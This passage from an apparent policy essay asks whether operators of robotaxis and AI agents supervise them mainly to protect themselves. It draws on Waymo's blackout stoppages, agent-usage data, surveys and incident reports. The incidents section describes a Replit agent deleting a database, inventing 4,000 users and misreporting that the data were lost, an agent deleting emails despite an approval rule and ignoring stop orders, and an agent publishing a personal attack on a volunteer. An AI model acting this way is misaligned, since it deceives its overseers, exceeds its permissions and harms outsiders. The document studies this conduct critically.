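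Adding assistants could still get stopped cars moving sooner. At an assumed $30 an hour, doubling Waymo's 70 assistants would cost about $350,000 a week, or 88 cents a ride, though probably less because some work in the Philippines, where wages are lower. Waymo would gain something from shorter waits because stalled cars annoy its customers, but it would not be paid for the time saved by passengers on a bus stuck behind the car.

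In their letters, none of the companies mentioned people stuck behind a stopped car as a reason for staffing levels. This is weak evidence of neglect, because Markey didn't ask about blocked streets. Tesla came closest when it justified remote driving partly as a way to move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it. Markey's office singled out remote driving as a safety concern, but it might be the quickest way to let a fire engine through.

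### Why a crash costs more than a blocked street

A company that injures someone can expect to pay. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Title 13, Division 1, Chapter 1, Article 3.8*, the state's text on deploying driverless cars, requires manufacturers to show that they can pay judgments for injury, death or property damage from collisions. The requirement does not cover delays. Bus passengers delayed 40 minutes won't sue, and a patient whose ambulance arrived late would struggle to prove that the delay, rather than the illness, caused the harm. In the accident model, λ is therefore much higher for crashes than for blocked streets.

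Even so, the losses a company faces from a crash do not always lead it to supervise well. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Until autumn 2017 Uber had put two employees in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record how the software behaved. It then gave both jobs to one person. In its 2019 report, the NTSB concluded that this change had increased the demands on the remaining operator and removed a safeguard against inattention. The operator in the Tempe car had been streaming a television programme on a phone. Uber could have reviewed video of its operators at work but rarely did.

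Uber had one supervisor per car, about 43 times as many as Waymo has now, and the supervision still failed. Uber also had a lot to lose. It suspended testing, left Arizona, settled with Herzberg's family and sold its self-driving business in 2020. As with Knight Capital, both hypotheses wrongly predict close supervision. When Uber resumed testing in late 2018, it returned to two people in each car.

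Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, shows the difference between the two harms more clearly. In August 2023, San Francisco officials were complaining that its cars kept stopping in the street. The City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), slides for an August 7 hearing, notes that Cruise did not disclose how long these stops lasted, while city records showed they ranged from minutes to hours. The fire department had counted 55 cases of interference by driverless cars that year. Three days after the hearing, the California Public Utilities Commission still voted to let Cruise and Waymo expand their paid services.

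On October 2 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024. The expansion had continued despite dozens of incidents in which driverless cars blocked fire crews, but this one crash shut the service down within weeks. The comparison is imperfect because the DMV also accused Cruise of misrepresenting the safety of its technology, and regulators might have been more lenient with a more candid company.

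Understaffing doesn't explain Cruise's problems. The company said it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, more than twice Waymo's present level. The New York Times reported 1.5 workers per car, but that figure included the wider operations staff. No assistant could have saved the pedestrian whom a Cruise car dragged, because the dragging started within seconds.

### The December 2025 power cut

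On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation helped to black out almost a third of San Francisco, including its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also sent so many confirmation requests that a backlog developed, and cars waited at junctions for answers.

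Waymo (2026) told the state's utilities commission that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, which lasted at least 53 hours in total. Waymo cautions that some stops had ordinary causes, such as heavy traffic, and says that in more than 96% of all the stops, the car drove on without anyone having to fetch it. Requests rose far above normal at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m.

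A shared queue works well when cars need help at different times, but during the blackout many cars had the same question at once. If all 829 cars had asked at the same moment, and all 70 assistants had been free to help San Francisco and needed 30 seconds for each answer, the last car would have waited about six minutes. Some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, as Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, pointed out. This is difficult to fix if assistants treat each car separately.

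*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved cars blocking public transport, and one bus or tram was delayed by 41 minutes.

Three incidents affected the fire department. At the substation where the power cut began, firefighters had to move a Waymo car to make room for more crews. Another car stopped an ambulance on its way to a call and delayed its arrival by 40 minutes. A third blocked a crew heading for a building fire in Chinatown. At 5:32 p.m., the city had sent companies a message to avoid that area, and 21 minutes later a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo, trying to have the car removed.

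Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. They spent a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. Meanwhile, the 911 centre was handling about 40% more calls than on an average day.

Thirty-one calls in five hours is about one every ten minutes. Two people with no other duties could probably have answered nearly all of them promptly, for $400 in total wages at $40 an hour. Answering a call doesn't by itself move a car, and other callers may have been using the same line. Still, a staffed line for dispatchers would have cost Waymo little.

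Waymo could also have foreseen the need for one. During another emergency, on June 8, 2025, dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the December stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

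Waymo seems to respond much faster after a collision. It designs its cars to alert staff in about a tenth of a second. When one of its cars struck a child in Santa Monica, an assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The child had minor injuries. The own-stake hypothesis predicts this difference, but the comparison is between one crash and one of the busiest evenings the company had ever had. A fairer test would use hotline waiting times on ordinary days, which neither Waymo nor the city has published.

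The cause of the backlog also complicates the charge of neglect. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests early on to keep cars from entering a junction at the wrong moment. The human check protected other road users from crashes, but once hundreds of cars were requesting it, the waiting cars blocked the road for everybody. Waymo has since given the cars more information about power cuts so that they send fewer requests, and has set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. These changes should shorten the queue without extra staff, and may well be more effective than hiring.

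At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and said that it had given hotline staff more training and set up a system for handling urgent problems first. But SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that the company would not say how many cars each remote operator covered or when it would expand its capacity to respond. SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to confuse the number of stops with the number of cars. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, told the hearing that police and firefighters were becoming "default roadside assistance" for the cars (quoted in Futurism).

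City officials have an interest in making the problem look serious, since they want the state to give them more data and influence. But they acknowledge that the large majority of the 911 calls had nothing to do with driverless cars, that they can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout, and that city staff were too busy to record every incident. First responders documented moving stranded cars in at least four incidents, while Waymo knew of two.

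According to the same filing, San Francisco has found that companies work most closely with local agencies when they are waiting for a permit decision. If that is right, the companies respond to harm on the streets, but mainly when it could affect their business.

### The freeway order of November 2026

Waymo resumed service in most of San Francisco the day after the power cut began. It faced a longer interruption in November 2026, when its cars repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones and one tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*), calling the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

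The order covers only California, but Waymo stopped driving on freeways in every city where it had offered the service. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction will last until the company corrects the problems. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and that its cars hit nothing.

A company such as Waymo can therefore lose part of its business by endangering road workers, even if it never has to pay them damages. Waymo's national pause went further than the order required, which could reflect concern for workers in other states or a wish to avoid similar orders there. A collision in Arizona would have seriously harmed both the workers and Waymo's business, so we can't tell from the pause which reason mattered more.

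More assistants might not have prevented these incidents. If a car doesn't detect that a lane is closed, the closure won't trigger a request for help, and Waymo's staff don't watch cars that haven't sent one.

### Rules on staffing and response times

China regulates the number of supervisors directly. Its transport ministry issued trial guidelines in December 2023 that require at least one remote safety officer for every three fully driverless taxis. Under that rule, a fleet of 3,000 cars would need 1,000 people on duty, about 14 times as many as Waymo had.

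A fixed ratio is easy to inspect, and it prevents a company from saving money by leaving cars unattended. But it requires the same number of people whether a car needs help every mile or every thousand miles. It also can't ensure that anyone is paying attention, as the Tempe crash showed with one person per car.

California has concentrated on how fast companies respond. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces rules, adopted on April 28, that require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds. Emergency officials can also declare an area off limits, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave. The previous December, one dispatcher waited 53 minutes on the hotline, and a car was still blocking the street near the Chinatown fire 21 minutes after the city's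 first message.

The announcement also covers licences, permits and training for remote staff, but gives no ratio of staff to cars. The deployment text extends the state's standards for remote staff from testing programmes to commercial services. Some of the new rules took effect at once and others later.

A response-time rule lets a company employ fewer people as its cars improve, provided it can still respond in time when many cars need help at once. If Waymo can do that with better software and a small reserve team, the city has little reason to care how many assistants it employs. But a company could answer within 30 seconds and still take half an hour to move the car. The two-minute rule is closer to what a fire crew needs, but it applies only after an official has closed the area.

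These rules turn part of the harm from blocked streets into a loss for the company. Since July 1, 2026, police have been able to issue notices for traffic violations by driverless cars, and manufacturers have 72 hours to respond, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Koopman told ABC7 News, in *Driverless cars can now get citations*, that even a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company and that the consequences matter more. The DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, operating area or speed, and a car that enters a closed emergency area can put the company's permit at risk.

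If companies respond mainly to their own losses, they should respond faster to first responders once these penalties apply, even though the danger to patients and fire victims hasn't changed. Regulators may be able to check this, because companies must also report when their vehicles become immobilised. However, it will be hard to attribute any improvement entirely to the rules, because Waymo was already changing its software and hotline before they took effect.

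### A low ratio and a good safety record

Waymo's strongest evidence against the charge that it supervises its cars too little is its crash record. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Its letter to Markey gave an earlier figure of 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death over the first 127 million miles. Waymo chose the method and the comparison group, but errors in either would have to be very large to reverse the result.

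As in the accident model, a more reliable machine needs less supervision, whoever bears the harm. Waymo's ratio of 43 cars per assistant may therefore be reasonable, and Cruise may have had more staff per car because its cars needed more help. The evidence for under-supervision is weak when it comes to crashes.

Crash statistics don't count blocked streets, even when a car stands in front of an ambulance for 40 minutes. To measure obstruction, we would need to know how many minutes driverless cars block traffic per million miles, and how that compares with human drivers, who also break down, double-park and get stuck in blackouts. San Francisco has asked the state to make the number, length and location of stops public. Waymo disclosed the number of stops on the day of the power cut but still claims confidentiality for the stoppage data in its quarterly reports.

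## Usage data and surveys on AI agents

Companies that supply AI models can observe supervision in far more detail than San Francisco could observe Waymo's assistants, because their services record every action an agent takes through them. Anthropic has published figures from nearly a million of these actions. Other researchers have asked the people who build and deploy agents how often a person steps in, and why.

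### How people supervise an agent

An agent works in a loop, in which it plans a step, carries it out, checks the result and adjusts the plan. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent that submits the receipts from a business trip. The agent reads the photo of each receipt, picks out the amount and the vendor, and files the expense in the company's system. If the system rejects a hotel charge as too high, the agent may stop and ask whether it should look up the expense policy. It does this through tools, which are programs and services it can operate, such as an email account or the expense system. Each use of a tool is called a tool call.

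A user can approve tool calls one at a time. In some of Anthropic's products, the user can set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so an agent might read a calendar freely but ask before it sends an invitation. The user can also approve in advance a written plan or everything the agent does in a session. Or the user can let the agent work and interrupt it when something looks wrong.

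The OECD's scale of autonomy, reproduced in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), distinguishes systems that act only if a person approves from systems that act unless a person stops them. The difference matters most when nobody is paying attention, because the first kind waits for approval while the second carries on.

People often combine several ways of supervising agents. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of supervision: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. A count of approvals therefore misses much of the supervision. For example, a developer who has blocked an agent from sending email will never see a prompt about email, but has supervised that risk more strictly than someone who approves every request.

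### Nearly a million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's API, the service through which other businesses build software on its models. Anthropic's own model, Claude, read each call along with the surrounding instructions and conversation, and rated its risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. The risk scale ran from calls where a mistake would have no consequences to calls where it could do substantial harm. The autonomy scale ran from agents following explicit instructions to agents operating independently.

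About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement. A person seemed to be in the loop in some way for 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. When its staff checked Claude's ratings, the ratings of no human involvement were nearly always right, but Claude sometimes labeled a transcript as involving a human when none was involved. For example, a transcript might contain a person's message only because the agent was moderating it. The estimates can also miss human involvement, because a customer's employees may review the agent's work later, outside Anthropic's view.

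A 0.8% rate of irreversible actions per call is less reassuring over a whole task. If these actions were spread randomly across calls, a task of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. They are probably concentrated in certain jobs, so most tasks have none and a few have many, as would the task of sending the accusation emails from the invented engineering firm. Anthropic's post doesn't give the number of the roughly 8,000 irreversible actions that had a person in the loop, which would be more useful here than the overall average.

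Human involvement fell from 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler or searching for unknown security flaws. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical in long tasks, and that complex work may come from experienced users who give agents more freedom. Neither explanation depends on who would suffer from a mistake. A security flaw in widely used software could harm many people, and if complex tasks also tend to have higher stakes, this result fits neither hypothesis well.

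Anthropic could follow whole sessions only in Claude Code, its coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving actions to monitoring the agent. That is plausible for the median turn, which lasted about 45 seconds. But the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people probably watched those from start to finish.

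In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Anthropic's other listed reasons were that users already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds. None of the listed reasons is about harm to another person. However, the list isn't exhaustive, and users have little opportunity to harm a stranger directly in most programming sessions.

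### Risk and autonomy by type of work

Anthropic grouped similar tool calls into clusters and averaged their scores. The last column of this table is inferred from the descriptions and is not part of Anthropic's data.

| What the agents did | Risk | Autonomy | Who would probably suffer from a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved reactive chemicals in laboratories | 4.8 | 2.9 | Laboratory staff and the laboratory |
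| Retrieved patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 | Patients, and the deployer if it had to pay a fine |
| Responded to fires and gave safety information | 3.6 | 5.2 | People near the fire |
| Put fixes into live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 | The deployer and its customers |
| Traded cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 | The trader |
| Sent meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 | Hardly anyone |

Few clusters scored high on both risk and autonomy. Both hypotheses predict this, but such clusters would also be rare if nobody thought about risk. If 5% of clusters were risky and 20% were highly autonomous, chance alone would put only 1% in both groups. In the riskiest of Anthropic's example clusters, agents hid code for stealing access keys inside ordinary software features. That cluster scored high on both measures (6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy), but Anthropic believes that many such cases were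 security tests.

Agents had less freedom with medical records than with cryptocurrency. The tighter limits on medical records fit both hypotheses, because showing a record to the wrong person could harm the patient and may also bring the clinic a penalty and drive patients away. The freedom given to cryptocurrency agents is harder to explain under the own-stake hypothesis, which predicts that traders who could lose their own money would watch closely. Perhaps the sums were small, or speed mattered more than caution. Anthropic can't tell whether anyone executed the trades for real.

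Fire response and software fixes are a better comparison because they have the same risk score. The agents had slightly more autonomy in fire response, where most of the harm would fall on people other than the deployer. The own-stake hypothesis predicts this direction, but the difference is only 0.4 points on a scale that Anthropic considers too rough for precise measurement. Fires also leave little time to wait for approval, which could also explain the difference.

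An agent's autonomy score doesn't measure how closely people supervise it, since an agent can follow detailed instructions while nobody watches, or make its own plan and submit every step for approval. The published risk score also combines all harm into one number, so an action that could ruin the user and one that could ruin a stranger might both score 6. Even with nearly a million scored tool calls, we can't tell whose losses people had in mind when they decided how closely to supervise.

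### A measurement that could separate the two

A better study would rate each action separately for the deployer's own loss, harm to its customers, harm to outsiders, and the share of the harm to outsiders that the deployer expects to pay for. It would also record how long the action takes to check and whether anyone can undo it. To measure supervision, it would record whether a person had to approve the action, how long that person looked at it, and whether they changed or stopped it.

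In the accident model, review time depends on L + wH, where w is the total weight that the deployer gives to harm to outsiders. That weight combines the share of the harm it expects to pay for (λ) with its concern for the rest (μ). Researchers could estimate w from data on review times, L and H, but to separate λ from μ they would need cases where λ is close to zero, such as harm that nobody can trace. In those cases, w is close to μ.

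A study could estimate μ by comparing how long people review two irreversible actions that are equally likely to fail and equally quick to check. The first could cost the deployer $1,000 and nobody else anything. The second could cost the deployer $100 and cause a stranger an untraceable loss of $10,000. If people reviewed both for the same time, μ would be 0.09, meaning that a dollar of the stranger's loss counts as much as nine cents of the deployer's own. With the illustrative values used earlier, the second action would get no review at a μ of 0, 3.2 minutes at 0.09 and 7.8 minutes at 1. Real review times vary for many other reasons, so the study would need a large sample, which model suppliers have, to find differences of this size.

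*How are AI agents used?* (2026) uses public data to sort 177,436 agent tools by whether they read information, analyse it or change something outside the agent. It finds that most tools in the last group are for medium-stakes work such as editing files, though some move money. Researchers could similarly classify tools by whose files or money they affect, but they often can't tell this from the tool alone. The same email tool can send a note to a colleague or an accusation to a stranger's employer, and a model supplier that sees only the address may not know which it is. The deployer usually knows, so researchers would probably have to combine usage records with a survey of deployers.

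### The reasons firms give

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, the most detailed survey so far, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and analysed survey answers about 86 agents in production or pilot use. The survey wasn't designed to distinguish between the two hypotheses, but it does include reasons. It found that 68% of the agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. Experimental prototypes ran for longer, so firms had apparently reduced their agents' freedom before putting them to work.

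Teams mostly attributed these limits to the agents' unreliability. Plans varied from run to run, and errors became more likely as tasks grew more complex. Checking was also hard to automate. Programmers can run tests on code, but a team using an AI agent for insurance learned of mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals. Of the 31 respondents who described how they evaluated their agents, 74% relied on people to judge the output. This includes checks during development, so it doesn't mean that people reviewed 74% of the agents' work.

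Some teams had a second AI model score its confidence in each output, sent the doubtful ones to an expert and spot-checked a random sample of the rest. This directs human attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. An output that is probably right would get at most a random check, even if an error in it would be disastrous for somebody.

Teams did consider consequences in other choices. Slightly more than half of the agents served the firm's own employees, and teams told Pan and colleagues that they started inside the firm because mistakes there did less damage and experts were at hand. Six teams allowed their agents only to read data. These precautions protect outsiders as well as the firm, so they fit both hypotheses. For agents that dealt with outsiders, teams used fixed sequences of actions and required approval at critical steps. Pan and colleagues attribute this to trust and economic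 consequences, which seems to fit the own-stake hypothesis better, though these outsiders were mostly customers.

When 29 respondents ranked the challenges they faced, 38% put technical performance first and 17% put compliance and user trust first. The category closest to harm to others, which covered transparency, accountability and preventing unjust outcomes, came first for one person (3%). But respondents were ranking what made agents difficult to build, and someone can care about fairness without finding it the hardest part of the job. Many respondents came from the researchers' professional networks, and the interviews and survey ended in November 2025, which is a long time ago for this technology.

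Software vendors have published newer surveys with less detail. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, reported in 2026 that people verified 69% of agents' decisions. This is close to Anthropic's 73%, but Dynatrace's figure comes from survey answers and Anthropic's from transcripts analyzed by a model, so the match may be a coincidence. The most common obstacle to wider use was "security, privacy, and compliance concerns", at 52%, and 45% had trouble deciding when an agent should need approval. A firm could cite security, privacy, and compliance because it feared a fine, feared losing its own data, or wanted to protect the people in its database.

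In a survey of executives by Zapier, which sells automation software, 26% said their companies approved every AI action that people could feasibly review, 29% approved most, 30% stepped in only for high-stakes actions, and 15% required no approval. Like "high-risk" in written policies, "high-stakes" could mean risk to the company or to outsiders. Zapier's example of what can go wrong without approval is an agent paying $5,000 to a fake supplier, a loss to the company using the agent.

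In these surveys, firms mention unreliable agents, the difficulty of checking their work, money, trust and compliance. They rarely mention harm to outsiders, but the vendors and researchers who ran the surveys hardly asked about it. It would help to also ask firms who would have been worst affected by the last mistake their reviewers caught.

### Default permissions in late 2026

Many users never change a product's settings, so the vendor's defaults partly determine how closely people supervise agents. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have the clearest rules among coding agents.

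When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, Claude Code asked by default before every file change and every shell command, a typed instruction to the computer's operating system (Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026)). Auto mode has since become the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a second AI model now reviews actions in place of the user, who can still switch to Manual mode. The increase in auto-approval from 20% to over 40% of sessions happened before this change, when users had to opt out of manual approval. Users on these plans who keep the default now see far fewer prompts.

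OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex, by contrast, has no network access by default and works in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer that usually contains only the current project. In the standard setup for lower-risk work, it asks for approval when it needs to go beyond these limits. The user answers these requests unless they have turned on the option described in OpenAI's *Auto-review*, which sends the requests to a second agent.

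| Action | Claude Code, Manual mode | Claude Code, auto mode | Codex, standard setup | Whom the rule mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing files | User approves most changes | Second model reviews | Free inside the project, asks outside it | The user |
| Running commands | User approves most commands | Second model reviews | Free inside the sandbox, asks to leave it | The user, and anyone who depends on the systems the command can reach |
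| Using the network | User approves most access | Second model reviews | Off | The user's private data, and outsiders whom the agent could contact or disrupt |

These rules all depend on the kind of action, not on who could be hurt. OpenAI says its rules are meant to protect "your code and data" and reduce misuse. The first aim concerns the user's own losses, while the second could include harm to outsiders. Turning off network access by default probably protects outsiders most, because an agent without a connection can't email anyone.

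However, the invented engineering firm deploys its agent to search public records and send emails, so it would have to grant network access on the first day. OpenAI's rules for its own use of Codex require approval for unfamiliar web domains, but an ordinary email service would be familiar, so the agent would be able to send the accusations without approval.

Auto mode has a similar gap. Anthropic says that it should catch dangerous actions that don't match what the user intended. Deleting the firm's only database while tidying up some files would clearly be such a mismatch, but an accusation against a stranger that the user had asked for would not. The reviewing model might block the accusation on other grounds, or Claude might refuse to write it, but the stated goal still protects the database better than the stranger. Users can close the gap with rules that block particular tools in every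 mode, but only if they think to do so. One of the engineers whom Vorwerck interviewed had stopped auto mode from approving messages to other people.

Vendors may care more about their customers' data than about strangers, because a customer who loses a database may cancel the subscription. The reason may also be technical. Software can easily recognise a deleted file or a new network connection, but predicting that an email will get someone fired requires knowledge of people and circumstances that the agent may not have.

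Vendors also want fewer interruptions. The makers of the coding tool Cursor designed its reviewing model to explain to the agent why it blocked an action, rather than simply prompt the user again. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, although the most productive teams may have been the first to adopt it. Anthropic also found that auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every safety measure it tested. If that holds outside Anthropic's tests, removing human approval may have done outsiders very little harm, because the approval wasn't protecting them much.

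### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's paid testers stopped fewer than one in seven of the plainly dangerous commands they saw. If a person had to approve each of the 73% of tool calls that seemed to have a human in the loop, and caught dangerous actions at the testers' rate, people would stop about 10% of all dangerous actions. The two figures come from different settings, so this calculation only illustrates how little protection a human in the loop can provide.

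Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review why supervisors' attention fails. The person who approves an agent's actions is usually also trying to get a job done with it. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, a habit called automation bias. Over time, supervisors may lose the skill to notice mistakes because the agent does the work that kept them in practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that it also applies to AI agents. Their paper relies largely on research into older kinds of automation and other uses of AI, and there is still little evidence on agents.

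Supervisors cope by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite experienced developers who assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts probably protect the deployer better than they protect outsiders, because firms write tests to catch changes that break their software but seldom to catch emails that are unfair to outsiders. Tired supervisors could therefore neglect outsiders more than their own firm even if they cared equally about both.

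*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) offers a way to measure real attention. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses while completing six programming tasks with an agent. Some of the agent's work contained an obvious defect, some a hidden one and some none. The researchers recorded how thorough participants thought they had been, what they did to check the work, and whether they found and fixed the hidden defect. A participant could feel thorough and still fail to find or fix it. A variation would test the two hypotheses directly if half of the defects cost participants part of their own payment and the other half, equally hard to spot, took the same amount from a stranger.

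An approval step can help a deployer shift blame even if nobody reads the prompts. Data & Society warns that the people who approve an agent's actions can become "liability sponges", who take the blame for failures they had no practical way to prevent. The model by De Chiara and colleagues includes operators who check only to shift liability, and an employer could likewise shift liability onto its own staff. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that deployers rotate supervisors, train them to recognise fatigue and keep their skills in practice. A firm that used approvals only to shift blame would have no reason to pay for these measures.

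## Incident reports on AI agents

When an agent does serious damage in public, the people involved often explain who was watching it and what they changed afterwards. If deployers care mainly about their own losses, we would expect them to tighten supervision sooner and more firmly after an agent harms them than after it harms outsiders.

### A customer's database

In July 2025, software investor Jason Lemkin was running a 12-day test of Replit's coding agent. He supervised it mostly through written instructions, some in capital letters. According to Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, on the ninth day the agent deleted the records of 1,206 executives and made up 4,000 users to cover the damage. It also told Lemkin that the data were gone for good. Lemkin wrote in a July 18 post, reproduced by LatestLY, that this was false, and he got the data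 back.

Replit reacted within days. In a post dated July 20, its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said staff had worked over the weekend to separate development databases from live ones. With the two separated, an agent could damage a test copy without touching the customer's real data. Masad also promised a refund and a postmortem, according to NDTV. Fortune lists two further changes, better rollback and a "planning-only" mode in which the agent discusses the work but can't alter anything. Replit's documentation now describes a way to restore a live database to an earlier point.

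Lemkin was the deployer and Replit was his supplier. He may have wanted closer supervision than the product allowed, since his company complained on its site, SaaStr, that users could not plan with the agent without putting live code at risk. Replit responded quickly to a paying customer who complained in public. It had sales to protect, so we can't tell from this case what it would have done for an outsider.

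### A researcher's inbox

Summer Yue directs research at Meta's superintelligence lab on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an agent that people can run on their own computers and connect to their email and calendars. She had tried it for weeks on a small test inbox before connecting it to her main one. She told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved (TechBriefly, 2026), but it deleted more than 200 emails anyway.

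Yue noticed while the deletion was under way and messaged the agent from her phone, ordering it to stop. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of these messages, which had no effect. She then ran to the computer and stopped the agent there. According to Yue, the agent lost the instruction to ask first because her real inbox was much larger than the test one, and it had to condense its record of the conversation to make room. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile*, an unsigned account, notes that nobody outside has confirmed this explanation and that OpenClaw's developers have published no postmortem.

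Yue was the deployer, the supervisor, the victim and the person who complained. She had set an approval rule, tested the agent where mistakes would do little harm, and intervened at once. The own-stake hypothesis predicts this care from someone whose own email is at risk. Her precautions didn't save the emails, because the approval rule existed only as a sentence in the agent's instructions. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again, but the promise offered little assurance because the agent had just lost an instruction.

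Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that Yue called her part in it a "rookie mistake". Careful people could easily make the same mistake. Relaxing supervision after a few weeks of good results is roughly what the Singapore Consensus recommends, but it works only if the new task resembles the old one.

### An attack on a volunteer

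The same month, another OpenClaw agent was contributing to open-source software under the name MJ Rathbun. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used charting library Matplotlib, rejected its code. Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new contributions, and the maintainers had set this task aside for beginners. In response, the agent published a roughly 1,100-word attack on Shambaugh's character.

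The agent's owner, who later came forward anonymously, barely supervised it. Shambaugh reproduces the owner's statement in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. In it, the owner describes sending the agent replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its work, the owner usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". The owner says they neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication. After the agent passed on complaints about it, the owner told the agent to act more professionally.

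The owner had taken much more care over their own data. The agent ran on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts so that it couldn't leak the owner's personal information. For everyone else, the main protection was an instruction in the agent's personality file not to be obnoxious or reveal private material. This roughly fits the own-stake hypothesis. But the difference in effort could explain part of the contrast, because setting up a virtual machine takes one afternoon, while reading every post takes time every day.

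This can't fully explain why the owner turned down supervision, because the agent was already bringing comments to the owner's attention, and reading a draft reply would have taken a minute or two. The owner called the project a social experiment, and an experimenter who wants to see what an agent does alone has a reason not to interfere. Strangers bore the risk without having agreed to it.

Shambaugh worked out from the agent's public activity that it published the attack eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of continuous work. It kept working for another 51 hours, and the owner left it running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked the owner to shut it down. By February 21 the owner had deleted the machine, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026).

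The damage was real but hard to value in money. About a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had read only its version. Shambaugh couldn't identify the owner, so λ in the accident model was close to zero, and a purely selfish owner could have ignored him. The actual owner eventually gave an explanation and switched the agent off, which suggests some concern for Shambaugh, or perhaps a fear of being identified.

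All this depends on an anonymous person's word. Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted alone at 75%, the chance that its owner directed or approved the attack at 20%, and the chance that a human was posing as an agent at 5%. If the owner did direct it, the case is harassment and is not evidence of how closely people supervise their agents.

### Unwanted thank-you notes

The AI Village is a public experiment in which a small charity, Sage, gives a group of AI agents a shared goal and their own computers and email accounts. On Christmas Day 2025 the goal was to do random acts of kindness. One agent found the address of Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, and sent him six paragraphs of gratitude. Pike responded with a furious and obscene post on social media.

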